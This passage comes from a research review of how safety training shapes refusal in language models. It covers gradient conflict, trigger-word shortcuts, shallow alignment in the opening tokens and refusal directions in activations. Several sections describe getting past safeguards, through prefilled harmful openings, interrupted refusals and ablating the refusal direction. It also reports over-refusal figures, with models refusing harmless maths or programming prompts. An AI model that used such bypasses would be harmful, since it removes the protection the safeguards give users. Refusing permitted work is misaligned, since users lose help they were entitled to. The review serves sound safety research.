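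Those experiments did not involve refusal, and more recent results on language models are more favourable to methods that handle conflict. In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave helpfulness and harmlessness a DPO loss each. Their method starts from the weighted sum of the two gradients and tilts it towards whichever goal would gain least, with a cap so that the tilt cannot override the weights the developer chose. It gave better trade-offs than the existing methods they compared it with, on Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Their convergence proof shows that the method settles at points where the weighted loss is flat, which is the same kind of point that plain summing is meant to reach. The method may get there faster or find a better point, but the trade-off between the goals remains.

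In *Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026), projecting the whole model's gradient at once did worse than projecting each module's gradient separately, and in some cases worse than naive mixing. With whole-model projection, a conflict in one module can change the updates to modules that had no conflict.

### Conflict in individual attention heads

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict one attention head at a time in three chat models of seven or eight billion parameters. They computed a safety gradient from 500 harmful prompts and a utility gradient from 500 questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. "Utility" here therefore means exam performance, which is only part of helpfulness. Each head's conflict score is

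C = [(1 − cosine) / 2] × e^(G − S)

The first factor runs from 0, when the gradients point the same way, to 1, when they point in opposite directions. G and S rank the head from 0 to 1 by how much general accuracy and refusal, respectively, change when the researchers switch it off. A head scores high if its gradients conflict and it matters more for exam questions than for refusing.

Few heads had high scores, and those that did were clustered in the middle and middle-to-deep layers, roughly 10 to 25, though the heads differed between models. The gradients conflicted only mildly. Converted back into cosines, the average scores for the quarter of heads where the gradients were most opposed were −0.26 in Llama, −0.14 in Qwen and −0.22 in Mistral. The average over all heads was about zero. If the two updates were equally long, a cosine of −0.26 would still leave each goal with 74% of the progress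 it would make alone.

*Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) reports compatible evidence from activations. In attention heads important to both values, the directions for harmlessness and helpfulness were 64 to 72 degrees apart on average in the four models tested. Opposed directions would be more than 90 degrees apart.

Cai and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half benign, changing only the query weights, which determine what each head looks for. They trained either all the heads or a quarter of them. Each cell in the table gives the average accuracy on four tests of knowledge and mathematics, followed by the average percentage of harmful prompts the model withstood.

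| Heads trained | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1 / 67.2 | 76.9 / 57.3 | 35.5 / 50.1 |
| All | 36.8 / 90.6 | 49.9 / 88.7 | 26.1 / 73.0 |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 56.0 / 91.8 | 54.8 / 77.3 | 19.3 / 70.2 |
| Random quarter | 57.8 / 94.4 | 70.5 / 78.6 | 30.9 / 66.1 |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3 / 92.6 | 73.3 / 81.5 | 32.5 / 65.1 |

Training the low-conflict quarter of heads preserved 5 to 19 more points of general accuracy than training high-conflict heads. It preserved only 2 to 4 more points than training a random quarter, so much of the benefit came from training fewer heads. In Qwen and Mistral, training every head gave safety scores 7 or 8 points higher than training the low-conflict quarter.

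Cai and colleagues attribute the loss of general ability mainly to the high-conflict heads, but one of their checks on Llama counts against this. The general score was 56.0 when they trained every head except the highest-conflict quarter, and 57.8 when they left out the lowest-conflict quarter instead. Accuracy collapsed only when they trained all the heads together, whichever quarter they added last. Some of that collapse may also reflect a change in how the model responds rather than a loss of ability. Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 87.4% to 20.8%, and in the published examples the model had stopped writing out its working and refused to calculate a babysitter's pay.

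Gradient conflict alone did not reliably predict how much MMLU accuracy a model lost per point of safety gained. Across four groups of heads, the correlation between the two was −0.13 in Llama, 0.52 in Qwen and 0.67 in Mistral. The combined score had a correlation of 0.94 or more in all three models, though each correlation is based on only four points. When the researchers mapped the conflict using maths problems instead of MMLU questions, the quarter of heads with the lowest conflict was no longer the best one to train.

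PCGrad recovered much of the lost ability when all heads were trained. Llama's general score rose from 36.8 to 59.7 with almost no loss of safety. Qwen's rose from 49.9 to 74.1, but its safety score fell by 12 points. However, PCGrad's utility gradient came from the MMLU questions, which were not in the ordinary fine-tuning data. Adding them to that data would have shown how much of the recovery came from projection and how much from the extra data.

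### Why a stock refusal scores so well

The second mechanism can operate without conflicting gradients. Early in their 2022 project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive. For example, the policies advised users who expressed any displeasure to seek therapy. The team concluded that reinforcement learning had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. The policy's answers to prompts meant to provoke harm scored near the top of the range that the reward model gave to the human comparison data, while its scores on ordinary prompts were unremarkable.

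A reply such as "I can't answer that" probably earns a very good score on a harmful prompt. To use it well, the model only has to recognise harmful requests. A good answer to an ordinary request takes knowledge and judgement specific to that request, so the model has far more to learn and its score rises more slowly.

The harmlessness labels added to the imbalance because they marked only the worse of two answers. Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps tries to talk the user out of it, which they called a "hostage negotiator". They planned to have workers choose the best possible reply in future. Early attempts at this had gone badly because some workers were confused by having to provoke harmful answers while rewarding the least harmful one.

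In the meantime, they partly solved the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. They still trained on both kinds of data together, so the improvement is hard to reconcile with the idea that including helpfulness data had made the refusals crude.

### Formatting cues and trigger words

In *DeShortcut-Align*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found the same easy score in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. They describe a formatting shortcut, which ties refusal to the chat template (the fixed markers that surround a user's message), and a lexical shortcut, which ties it to sensitive words such as "exploit". Both cues are common in safety data but don't show what the user intends.

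Liu and colleagues tracked a reinforcement learning run and divided it into three phases:

1. Over the first 40 steps, the reward climbed quickly and the model came to depend more on the template. Its defences weakened when the researchers removed the markers.
2. From step 40 to step 100, that dependence shrank while over-refusal kept rising, which they interpret as a shift from formatting to trigger words.
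3. After step 100, the reward levelled off near its maximum and the learning signal faded.

The training algorithm explains the last phase. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) samples several answers to each prompt and judges each one against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group spread

If every answer in the group is a refusal with full marks, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no further training signal. So if the model learned to refuse by detecting the word "exploit", the prompt will not train it to identify what the user wants.

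The team tried a separate fix for each shortcut. To counter the trigger-word shortcut, they masked each word of a harmful prompt in turn to find the words that most affected the refusal, then had GPT-4o write harmless prompts containing those words. To counter the formatting shortcut, they hid the template from the model's attention and trained the model to give the same safe answer without it. The table shows the results for a seven-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, with over-refusal averaged over three test sets.

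| Training | Harmful prompts resisted (%) | Drop without template (points) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Standard GRPO | 99.9 | 6.5 | 74.3 |
| With matched harmless prompts | 98.4 | 12.9 | 28.7 |
| With hidden template | 99.3 | 2.6 | 70.0 |
| With both | 97.1 | 3.6 | 31.0 |

The harmless prompts account for almost all of the fall in over-refusal. They also doubled the model's dependence on the template, perhaps because removing one shortcut made the model rely more on the other. With both fixes, the model resisted 97.7% of automated jailbreak attacks of three kinds, compared with 92.7% after standard GRPO. Refusal therefore carried over better to unfamiliar attacks when training included more harmless prompts.

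### Over-refusal in current models

A model that refuses because of trigger words is likely to also refuse harmless prompts that contain them. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process". Over-refusal is therefore a useful sign that a model relies on this kind of shortcut. It has become harder to interpret in deployed systems, because the refusal may not come from the chat model.

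*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the best models had nearly saturated the classic over-refusal tests. On a harder set, OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked Claude Opus 5 on 17.4% of prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal. Counting stock phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot" was also an unreliable way to measure refusal. It overstated GPT-5 mini's refusal rate, at 32.8% compared with the judges' 20.9%, because the model often opened with a refusal and then answered. It understated the rate for Opus 5, at 7.0% compared with the judges' 11.5%.

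Refusal rates vary most in biology. In *RefusalBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of attempts at a small set of benign research prompts, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the whole test, which also includes borderline prompts. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5 each refused at most 0.4% of medical and biomedical text questions, but Fable 5 refused far more often. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced changes that made biology questions trigger a switch to a weaker model about 85% less often. Because these changes were to the safeguards around the model, the improvement isn't evidence about how the model learned to refuse.

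### The mixture or the refusals

Open models allow a cleaner test because researchers can choose the training data and leave out the classifier. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. A prompt about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about retrieving documents from it "legally and securely". They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything.

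The model refused 4% of the cleaned-up prompts before this training, all of them after training on refusals alone, and 71% after training on refusals mixed with ordinary instruction data. This is evidence against the idea that mixing in helpfulness data made refusal crude, because the model trained only on refusals drew no finer distinctions.

The ordinary data were still a poor remedy. The model trained with about 22,000 general examples refused 96% of GSM8K's maths problems. When Xue and colleagues replaced those examples with 248 harmless ones built from the cleaned-up prompts, it refused 1%. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard set also fell, from nearly 100% to 59%, but the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. All these figures come from matching stock phrases, but even an error of 12 points, as with GPT-5 mini, would not explain gaps this large.

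Gradient conflict could still explain why joint training makes slower progress on each goal, or why safety training damages general abilities. Both problems come from sharing weights, much like the interference that Tanwar and Atanasova studied in reward models. Refusing a harmless prompt because of its vocabulary is a different failure, since it appears without any helpfulness data and the right harmless examples reduce it.

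The wording of the refusals matters even when the mixture stays the same. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful prompts, and varied only the answers to the harmful ones. Some answers opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, while others gave only the reasons. The table shows how often Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmless prompts from XSTest and with harmful prompts from two other sets.

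| Answers to harmful prompts in training | Harmless, XSTest | Harmful, AdvBench | Harmful, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reasons | 39% | 2% | 2% |
| Reasons only | 71% | 2% | 6% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 80% | 4% | 5% |

Without the stock refusal, the model answered far more harmless prompts and only slightly more harmful ones. Across four sets of jailbreak-style prompts, average compliance was about the same with the stock refusal (21%) as with reasons only (20%).

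In another experiment, Kim and Kim tied the effect to particular words by adding the stock refusal only to training answers whose prompts contained one chosen word. When the word was "shoot", compliance with harmless prompts about shooting fell to 72%, while models trained with the refusal attached to other words stayed at 88% to 90%. Putting the non-refusal "Thank you for asking!" before every set of reasons also cut compliance on XSTest's harmless prompts, from 71% to 44%. Compliance was 55% with fifteen differently worded refusals, compared with 39% with one fixed refusal. Much of the drop in compliance therefore came from starting all 256 training answers the same way.

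## Why safety training changes mostly the first words

Kim and Kim's results suggest that a model very easily picks up the opening words of its training refusals. Qi and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in released chat models, where safety training seems to change mainly the first few tokens of an answer. Their paper is the main evidence that safety training is shallow when measured by output tokens. ICLR (2025), the machine learning conference that published the paper, gave it one of three Outstanding Paper awards.

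### Comparing a chat model with its base model

Qi and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B-Chat and an instruction-tuned Gemma-7B with their base models. They took 330 harmful instructions from a test set called HEx-PHI and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. At each position in these answers, they then measured the KL divergence between the chat model's next-token probabilities and the base model's:

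divergence at token k = sum over all possible tokens of π_chat × log(π_chat / π_base)

Suppose that at the first position the chat model assigns a probability of 96% to a refusal and 4% to anything else, while the base model assigns 5% and 95%. The divergence is then 2.71. Twenty tokens into the harmful answer, the chat model might assign the obvious next word 90% and the base model 88%, for a divergence of only 0.002. These values are invented, but in the actual measurements for both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was also much higher over the first few tokens than over later ones.

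The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest given that token. Qi and colleagues illustrate the risk with an extreme case in which training cuts the first factor to 0 and leaves the second at 1. The model then never starts the harmful answer itself, but if something else supplies the first token, the model is certain to complete the answer.

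The real models were less extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat gave no harmful answers when it wrote its own opening. When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content in 42% of cases, rising to 52% with ten tokens and 57% with forty. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, as the diagnosis predicts. But even after forty harmful tokens, the model avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so some of its safety behaviour extended past the opening.

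### A base model that begins by refusing

On the same 330 instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi and colleagues began the base models' answers with such openings, though these models had received no safety training. The table shows how often GPT-4 judged each base model's answers harmful.

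| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

In the table, the base models were about as safe as the chat models when given the longest refusal opening. Text that starts as a refusal rarely goes on to grant the request, and a base model learns that pattern in pretraining. A developer could therefore get most of the visible safety by making refusal openings more likely and changing nothing else. The divergence profiles suggest that the two chat models use this shortcut.

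Qi and colleagues attribute this to the training process, which doesn't control how far into an answer safety behaviour extends. People who write example answers for SFT don't begin to help with something harmful and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, the policy learns from its own answers. Once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never writes a harmful opening, so it receives no penalty for what it would have written next. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) describes the same gap in the data as a "refusal position bias" and adds that a model that can refuse only at the start has to decide from the request alone, without the further evidence that the content of its answer would provide.

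### Why later tokens teach little

Refusals in the training data do have later tokens, often hundreds of them, so it isn't obvious why these should have little effect. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, offer an explanation. Autoregressive consistency is their name for a language model's tendency to carry on as the text has begun. Their argument has four steps:

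1. In SFT, the loss on one token of a training refusal is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives that token. The model computes p from a score for each token in its vocabulary. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's score has size 1 − p, so training pushes hardest on tokens that the model finds unlikely.
2. A base model seldom opens with a refusal. If it gives the first refusal token a probability of 0.05, the slope is 0.95.
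3. The training example then supplies that opening as context for the tokens that follow. The base model already knows how to continue a refusal, so it might give a later token a probability of 0.99. The slope there is 0.01, which is 95 times smaller.
4. The update therefore changes the opening and leaves later tokens almost as they were. Their probabilities are still close to 1 at the next update, so the same thing happens again, and the pattern lasts throughout training.

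DPO has the same per-token terms for both answers in a pair. Once a harmful answer is well under way, the base model also assigns a very high probability p to its next token, so 1 − p is small and DPO does little to lower p.

To turn this into a theorem, Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position the base model gives every next token in the training answers a probability above 1 − ε, where ε can be as small as one likes. They then prove that the gradient from each later token is at most

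C × √(2ε) / (1 − ε)

where C limits how strongly the weights affect the scores. As ε shrinks, so does this limit, and the later probabilities stay close to the base model's.

### Measured probabilities

Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and recorded the probability the model gave to each successive token. The average probability rose sharply over the first few positions, as they expected, but levelled off at around 0.5.

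An average probability of 0.5 means an average slope of 0.5. The first token's slope cannot exceed 1, so it is at most about twice the later average, rather than 95 times. The theorem's limit also rules nothing out at ε = 0.5, because it equals 2C and no token's gradient can exceed about 1.4C.

The argument is also weaker for long responses. One Llama-2-7B-Chat refusal that Qi and colleagues quote runs to 325 tokens. Even if 300 later tokens had a slope of only 0.01 each, the total would be 3, which is more than the opening token's 0.95. The updates would partly cancel because they push towards different words, but a small gradient per token doesn't guarantee a small gradient overall. The theorem also requires a learning rate that shrinks as the number of training steps grows. This limits how far the weights can move in total, and an ordinary training run doesn't have to meet that condition.

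Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that the measurements support only a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption. They argue that 0.5 is high for ordinary prose, because several wordings would usually do equally well. This is a reasonable defence of the intuition, because much of the later gradient may make one phrasing of a refusal more likely than another without making the model safer. But the later probabilities would still move, while the theorem implies that they stay close to the base model's.

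In a more direct test of this tendency, they interrupted a refusal at a random point with a short harmful passage and let the model continue. In more than 75% of cases, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B-it did not return to refusing. The test counted a failure whenever the next 50 tokens contained no phrase from a list of refusal phrases, so it would also have counted harmless or incoherent text. Even so, the result suggests that the models followed the most recent text more than the answer as a whole, since many of the interrupted refusals were already well under way. Protecting the opening of an answer would not be enough to prevent this.

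### The same prediction without helpfulness data

Lyu and colleagues' derivation uses SFT and DPO losses computed only on harmful prompts, with nothing that rewards helpfulness. It therefore predicts that training on refusals alone would also change mainly the opening tokens. If the argument is even roughly right, safety behaviour can be shallow on this measure without joint training.

For reinforcement learning, Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different route. The objective in this analysis is to minimise

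λ × expected harm + drift from the base model

where λ sets how much harm counts. Young follows how the expected harm of the finished answer changes as the model writes each token. The gradient at a given position is the covariance between that expected harm and the direction in which the weights would make the chosen token more likely. If every possible next token leaves the expected harm the same, the covariance is zero and the position contributes nothing to reducing harm. Young calls the last position that still affects the outcome the "harm horizon".

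In the base-model results above, starting Llama-2-7B's answer with "I apologize, but I cannot" lowered the chance of a harmful answer from 0.686 to 0.021. If each answer is classed as either harmful or harmless, the variance in harm is about 0.22 before the opening and 0.02 after it. The opening therefore largely determines whether the answer is harmful, and later tokens make little difference.

Young concludes that standard objectives cannot produce deep alignment, however well developers optimise them. That holds only if a response's first words settle whether it is harmful, which depends on the model. Young calculates expected harm from the model's own continuations, so if a model sometimes abandons a harmful answer halfway through, its later tokens affect the harm and receive a gradient. Shallow refusal may sustain itself, because a model that never abandons a harmful answer gets no gradient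 that would teach it to, but this isn't mathematically inevitable for every model.

Young's analysis is entirely theoretical, but its prediction can be tested. Because a network uses the same weights at every position, training on the opening of an answer can also shift later probabilities. Young expects these shifts to be unrelated to harm and to leave the model no more likely to return to a refusal. A high divergence late in an answer would therefore be poor evidence of deep safety unless researchers also measured how often the model recovers.

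Helpfulness data could still make the problem worse. Ordinary training answers carry on as they began, so they may strengthen the tendency Lyu and colleagues describe. We can't tell from their training experiments whether this happens, because half of every batch was ordinary instructions. A direct test would be to train one model on refusals alone and another on a mixture, as Xue and colleagues did for over-refusal, and compare their divergence profiles.

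### Undertrained positions

In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning* (AAAI-26), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues also blame the way language models learn from sequences. Early tokens influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while a late token contributes little beyond its own term. The researchers argue that SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO all leave later positions undertrained for this reason.

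In Llama 3.1 8B, the divergence between the chat and base models on harmful prompts fell from about 1.8 at the start to about 0.5 by the end of the first 20 tokens. Training therefore changed the later positions too, but by less. Divergence also fell on benign prompts, so some of the concentration in the first tokens that Qi and colleagues found may come from chat training in general, which also teaches a model how to begin an ordinary reply.

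*Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) offers further evidence that the pattern extends beyond safety. It reports that a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each answer in a general preference dataset outperformed one trained on the complete answers. However, the first 40% can be hundreds of tokens, so this signal is much less concentrated than one confined to a few opening words.

Bach and colleagues locate undertrained positions by counting "base-favored tokens", which the base model gives a higher probability than the chat model does. On harmful prompts they found about 45 at the first positions and 35 from the fifteenth onwards, compared with 30 and 25 on benign prompts. They take the higher counts on harmful prompts as a sign of incomplete safety learning.

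The count is a doubtful measure of that. If training had left a position unchanged, the two models would give identical probabilities there and the count would be zero. A high count therefore means the models differ, and the counts were highest at the opening, where training had changed the model most. The most frequent of these tokens were formatting and punctuation, such as line breaks and brackets. For this analysis the researchers compared a Llama 3.1 base model with a Llama 3 chat model, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

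They also tested whether the tokens matter by penalising them while the model wrote its answer. Each penalty depended on how strongly the base model preferred the token. When the researchers supplied the first four tokens of a harmful answer, the penalty reduced the attack success rate from 47.5% to 0.2%, and scores on most tests of general ability changed by less than two points. The penalty exaggerates the differences between the chat model and its base, so the result suggests that the differences remaining after the opening still favour safety. This counts against Young's prediction, though a position just after the fourth token is still early in the answer. The penalty also raised the divergence to between 6 and 10, far above the chat model's own level. A low attack success rate also doesn't show that the replies were sensible refusals.

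### Training methods that reach later tokens

Changing the training recipe can make safety training affect later tokens more, which suggests that sequence learning alone doesn't confine safety to the opening tokens. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares standard DPO with a version that presents the data in stages. Between tokens 20 and 100 of an unsafe answer, standard DPO lowered each token's log-probability by an average of 3.3 across three models, while the staged version lowered it by 9.0.

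A drop of 3.3 in natural log-probability makes a token about 27 times less likely, so even standard DPO had a large effect well past the opening, contrary to what Lyu and colleagues' theorem would suggest. DPO trains on complete harmful answers as the rejected side of each pair, which gives it a training signal at those later positions. The staged version roughly tripled the total drop over the whole answer and multiplied the drop at later positions by 2.7, so it strengthened the effect throughout the answer without shifting it towards the end.

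Safety training can also change a reasoning model's behaviour well past the first words. In *SAVeR²*, Sun and colleagues trained a model to reason about safety before answering. Its divergence from the starting model stayed high throughout the reasoning and final answer on safety data, but very low on general data.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence on what determines which part of a response training changes most. Its models first write a short assessment of what the user wants, then state a decision to comply or refuse, and then reply. The researchers trained them by reinforcement learning on equal numbers of harmful and benign conversations, and compared each trained model with an untrained one given the same instructions. The divergence between the two models spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision rather than at the first tokens,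 and faded during the reply.

The change therefore appeared later in the output, where the model now made its decision. Half of the conversations were benign, so this is also a case where joint training affected more than the opening words. For the Llama version trained with the simpler of two rewards, which checked only the stated decision, the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks rose from 66.3% to 90.4%. Over-refusal on XSTest also rose, from 8.0% to 20.4%, so moving the decision did not make the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

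### Signals of harm late in an answer

In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found evidence in several families of chat models that a model continuing a harmful answer has an internal sign that something is wrong, but that this sign doesn't affect what it writes. They first confirmed that refusal rates also collapse in newer models after a harmful opening. On a set of harmful requests called AdvBench, 25 tokens of a harmful answer cut refusal rates from nearly 100% to below 10% in models that included OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate fell more slowly but was below 25% after 100 tokens.

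The team then looked at the models' activations partway through harmful and harmless answers. At each point they inserted the header (the fixed markers that normally open the model's turn) and trained a linear classifier on the activations at those markers. The classifier identified harmful answers with more than 99.5% accuracy. On other sets of harmful requests, such classifiers still caught nearly all harmful answers after 2,500 tokens. Classifiers trained on the activations at the last word of the answer did consistently worse.

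A classifier can find information that the model never uses, so this result alone doesn't show that the signal could affect behaviour. But inserting the header and letting the model continue often made it refuse, with no extra training. For Claude Sonnet 4, this restored the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens of a harmful answer. Safety training seems to have linked refusal to the markers at the start of a turn, much like the formatting shortcut that Liu and colleagues found in reasoning models.

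A model's activations can also distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones even when the model doesn't refuse. In a DeepSeek model with weaker safety training, inserting the header was less effective at producing refusals, but the classifier still caught nearly all harmful answers.

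## The directions inside a model that control refusal

Zhang and colleagues' classifiers detected signs of harm in a model's activations without changing them. Other researchers edit the activations while a model runs and check whether it still refuses. In many chat models, removing a single direction from the activations stops nearly all refusals, which is the best-known evidence that refusal is shallow inside the network.

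### Subtracting one average from another

A layer's activations at one token form a list of 1,536 numbers in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and 5,120 in the 14-billion-parameter version. To find a refusal direction, researchers record these activations for a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, at the same layer and token position. They then take the difference in means:

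direction = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

Suppose a model's activations for each prompt were a list of only two numbers. Two harmful prompts give (3, 6) and (5, 6), which average (4, 6). Two harmless prompts give (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), and dividing by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A prompt's dot product with (0.6, 0.8) measures how strongly it expresses that direction. A new harmful prompt at (5, 5) scores 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7, while the harmless prompt at (2, 1) scores 2.

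Researchers intervene on the direction in two ways. Ablation subtracts a prompt's whole component along the direction. The harmful prompt becomes (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6), and its score falls from 7 to 0. If the model stops refusing, refusal depended on that component. Addition, also called steering, moves activations along the direction. Adding (3, 4) moves the harmless prompt from (2, 1) to (5, 5) and raises its score from 2 to 7. If the model now refuses the harmless prompt, adding the direction was enough to cause the refusal.

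Neither test shows what the direction represents. The two sets of prompts differ in topic, harmfulness and whether the model refuses them, and the subtraction combines all these differences.

### The single-direction result

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma and Llama families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding more of it made the model refuse harmless ones. They selected each direction from many candidates taken at different layers and token positions, so although such a direction exists in each model, most candidates may control refusal poorly or not at all.

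Ablation did little harm to general ability, except, among the standard benchmarks, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, repeated the ablation on seven Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, and TruthfulQA scores fell by 3 to 8 points. When they searched for a direction that would control refusal without changing answers to harmless prompts, the average drop shrank from 5.6 points to 3.1. Part of the drop therefore came from other information in the difference-in-means direction.

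This counts against a strong version of the entanglement argument. If refusal and helpfulness relied on the same activations throughout, removing refusal should have badly damaged ordinary answers, but the models evidently kept most of their helpfulness.

Arditi and colleagues named the direction after its effect but cautioned that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger, or have no simple meaning.

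### Cones and independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues then asked whether the direction was unique, and looked for cones of directions. A cone is the set of directions made by combining a few perpendicular ones with weights of zero or more. In two dimensions, the cone built from (1, 0) and (0, 1) covers a quarter of the plane and includes (0.6, 0.8). If a whole cone controls refusal, every direction in it should pass both tests.

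All the models tested had cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions. The larger cones were less reliable, since more of the directions sampled from them had only a weak effect when ablated. Within the Qwen2.5 family, bigger models had cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their longer activation vectors leave room for more distinct directions.

Perpendicular directions can still belong to one mechanism. Removing one doesn't change how strongly the model expresses the other at that layer, but later layers mix the two, and Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing either direction weakened the other in later layers. They therefore set a stricter standard, under which removing one direction must not change how strongly the model expresses the other at any layer. Several directions met this standard and still affected refusal. In the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2, removing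 more of them together prevented more refusals, which suggests that each captures a different part of the mechanism.

The model may not normally use all of these directions, because an optimiser found them by searching for anything that would change refusals, and every search used the same target answers. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that altered prompts could suppress one, so text can affect at least that direction. Even a five-dimensional cone takes up only 0.3% of the 1,536 dimensions in the smallest Qwen2.5 model they tested. The control of refusal is therefore more complicated than Arditi and colleagues described, but it still involves few of the model's dimensions.

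### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that aren't harmful, such as a question with missing information or one that assumes the model has a body. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied three chat models of seven to nine billion parameters and computed a separate direction for each of eleven categories, including hate speech, help with crimes, incomplete requests and over-refusal. In Gemma, the angle between two of these directions was typically about 53 to 66 degrees (a cosine of 0.4 to 0.6), and some pairs were close to perpendicular.

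Yet adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect. On the test set, each model originally refused half of the prompts it should refuse and half of the benign ones. Steering Gemma along any one of the directions raised both refusal rates to at least 92%. The responses differed mainly in style. The direction for incomplete requests produced terse expressions of confusion, and the one for humanising requests made the model stress that it isn't human.

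These figures could not differ much between directions, because nearly every prompt was refused. But Joad and colleagues found the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal at weaker strengths too. In one exception, the direction for incomplete requests left both of Qwen's rates at about 50%, where they had started.

Ablation gave less uniform results. Removing one category's direction often changed few of the refusals in a pooled test, while removing a direction computed from all eleven categories changed 70% to 87% of them. An invented example shows how directions can have similar effects when added but not when removed. Suppose activations have three components, where the first is a shared refusal signal and the other two are specific to hate speech and to incomplete requests. The hate-speech direction is (1, 1, 0) and the incomplete-request direction is (1, 0, 1), which gives a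 cosine of 0.5. Adding either one strengthens the shared signal by the same amount. But ablating the hate-speech direction from activations at (1, 0, 1) leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the remaining half of the shared signal may be enough for a refusal.

Joad and colleagues found evidence for a shared signal using sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A small core of features recurred across the categories, while a larger number were specific to particular topics or styles.

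They report that ablating the general safety direction made safety refusals collapse but left 30% to 50% of refusals in the non-safety categories. This is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, where the same direction changed only 2% to 14% of refusals even though safety categories made up a large part of the set. The evidence that ordinary safety refusals share one removable component is therefore weaker here than in the 2024 study.

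### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model normally refuses harmful prompts and answers harmless ones, so a direction that tracks harm is hard to distinguish from one that tracks refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by studying harmful prompts that the model answered and harmless prompts that it refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for these harmful prompts resembled those for other harmful prompts, and activations for the harmless ones resembled those for other harmless prompts. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, the activations resembled those for prompts that got the same response.

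In Llama 2, the directions for harmfulness and refusal had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) reports that the gap between them varies by layer and is widest in the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and that five model families show a similar structure.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so Zhao and colleagues needed another test to distinguish them. They described a user's request, asked whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a request about baking a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

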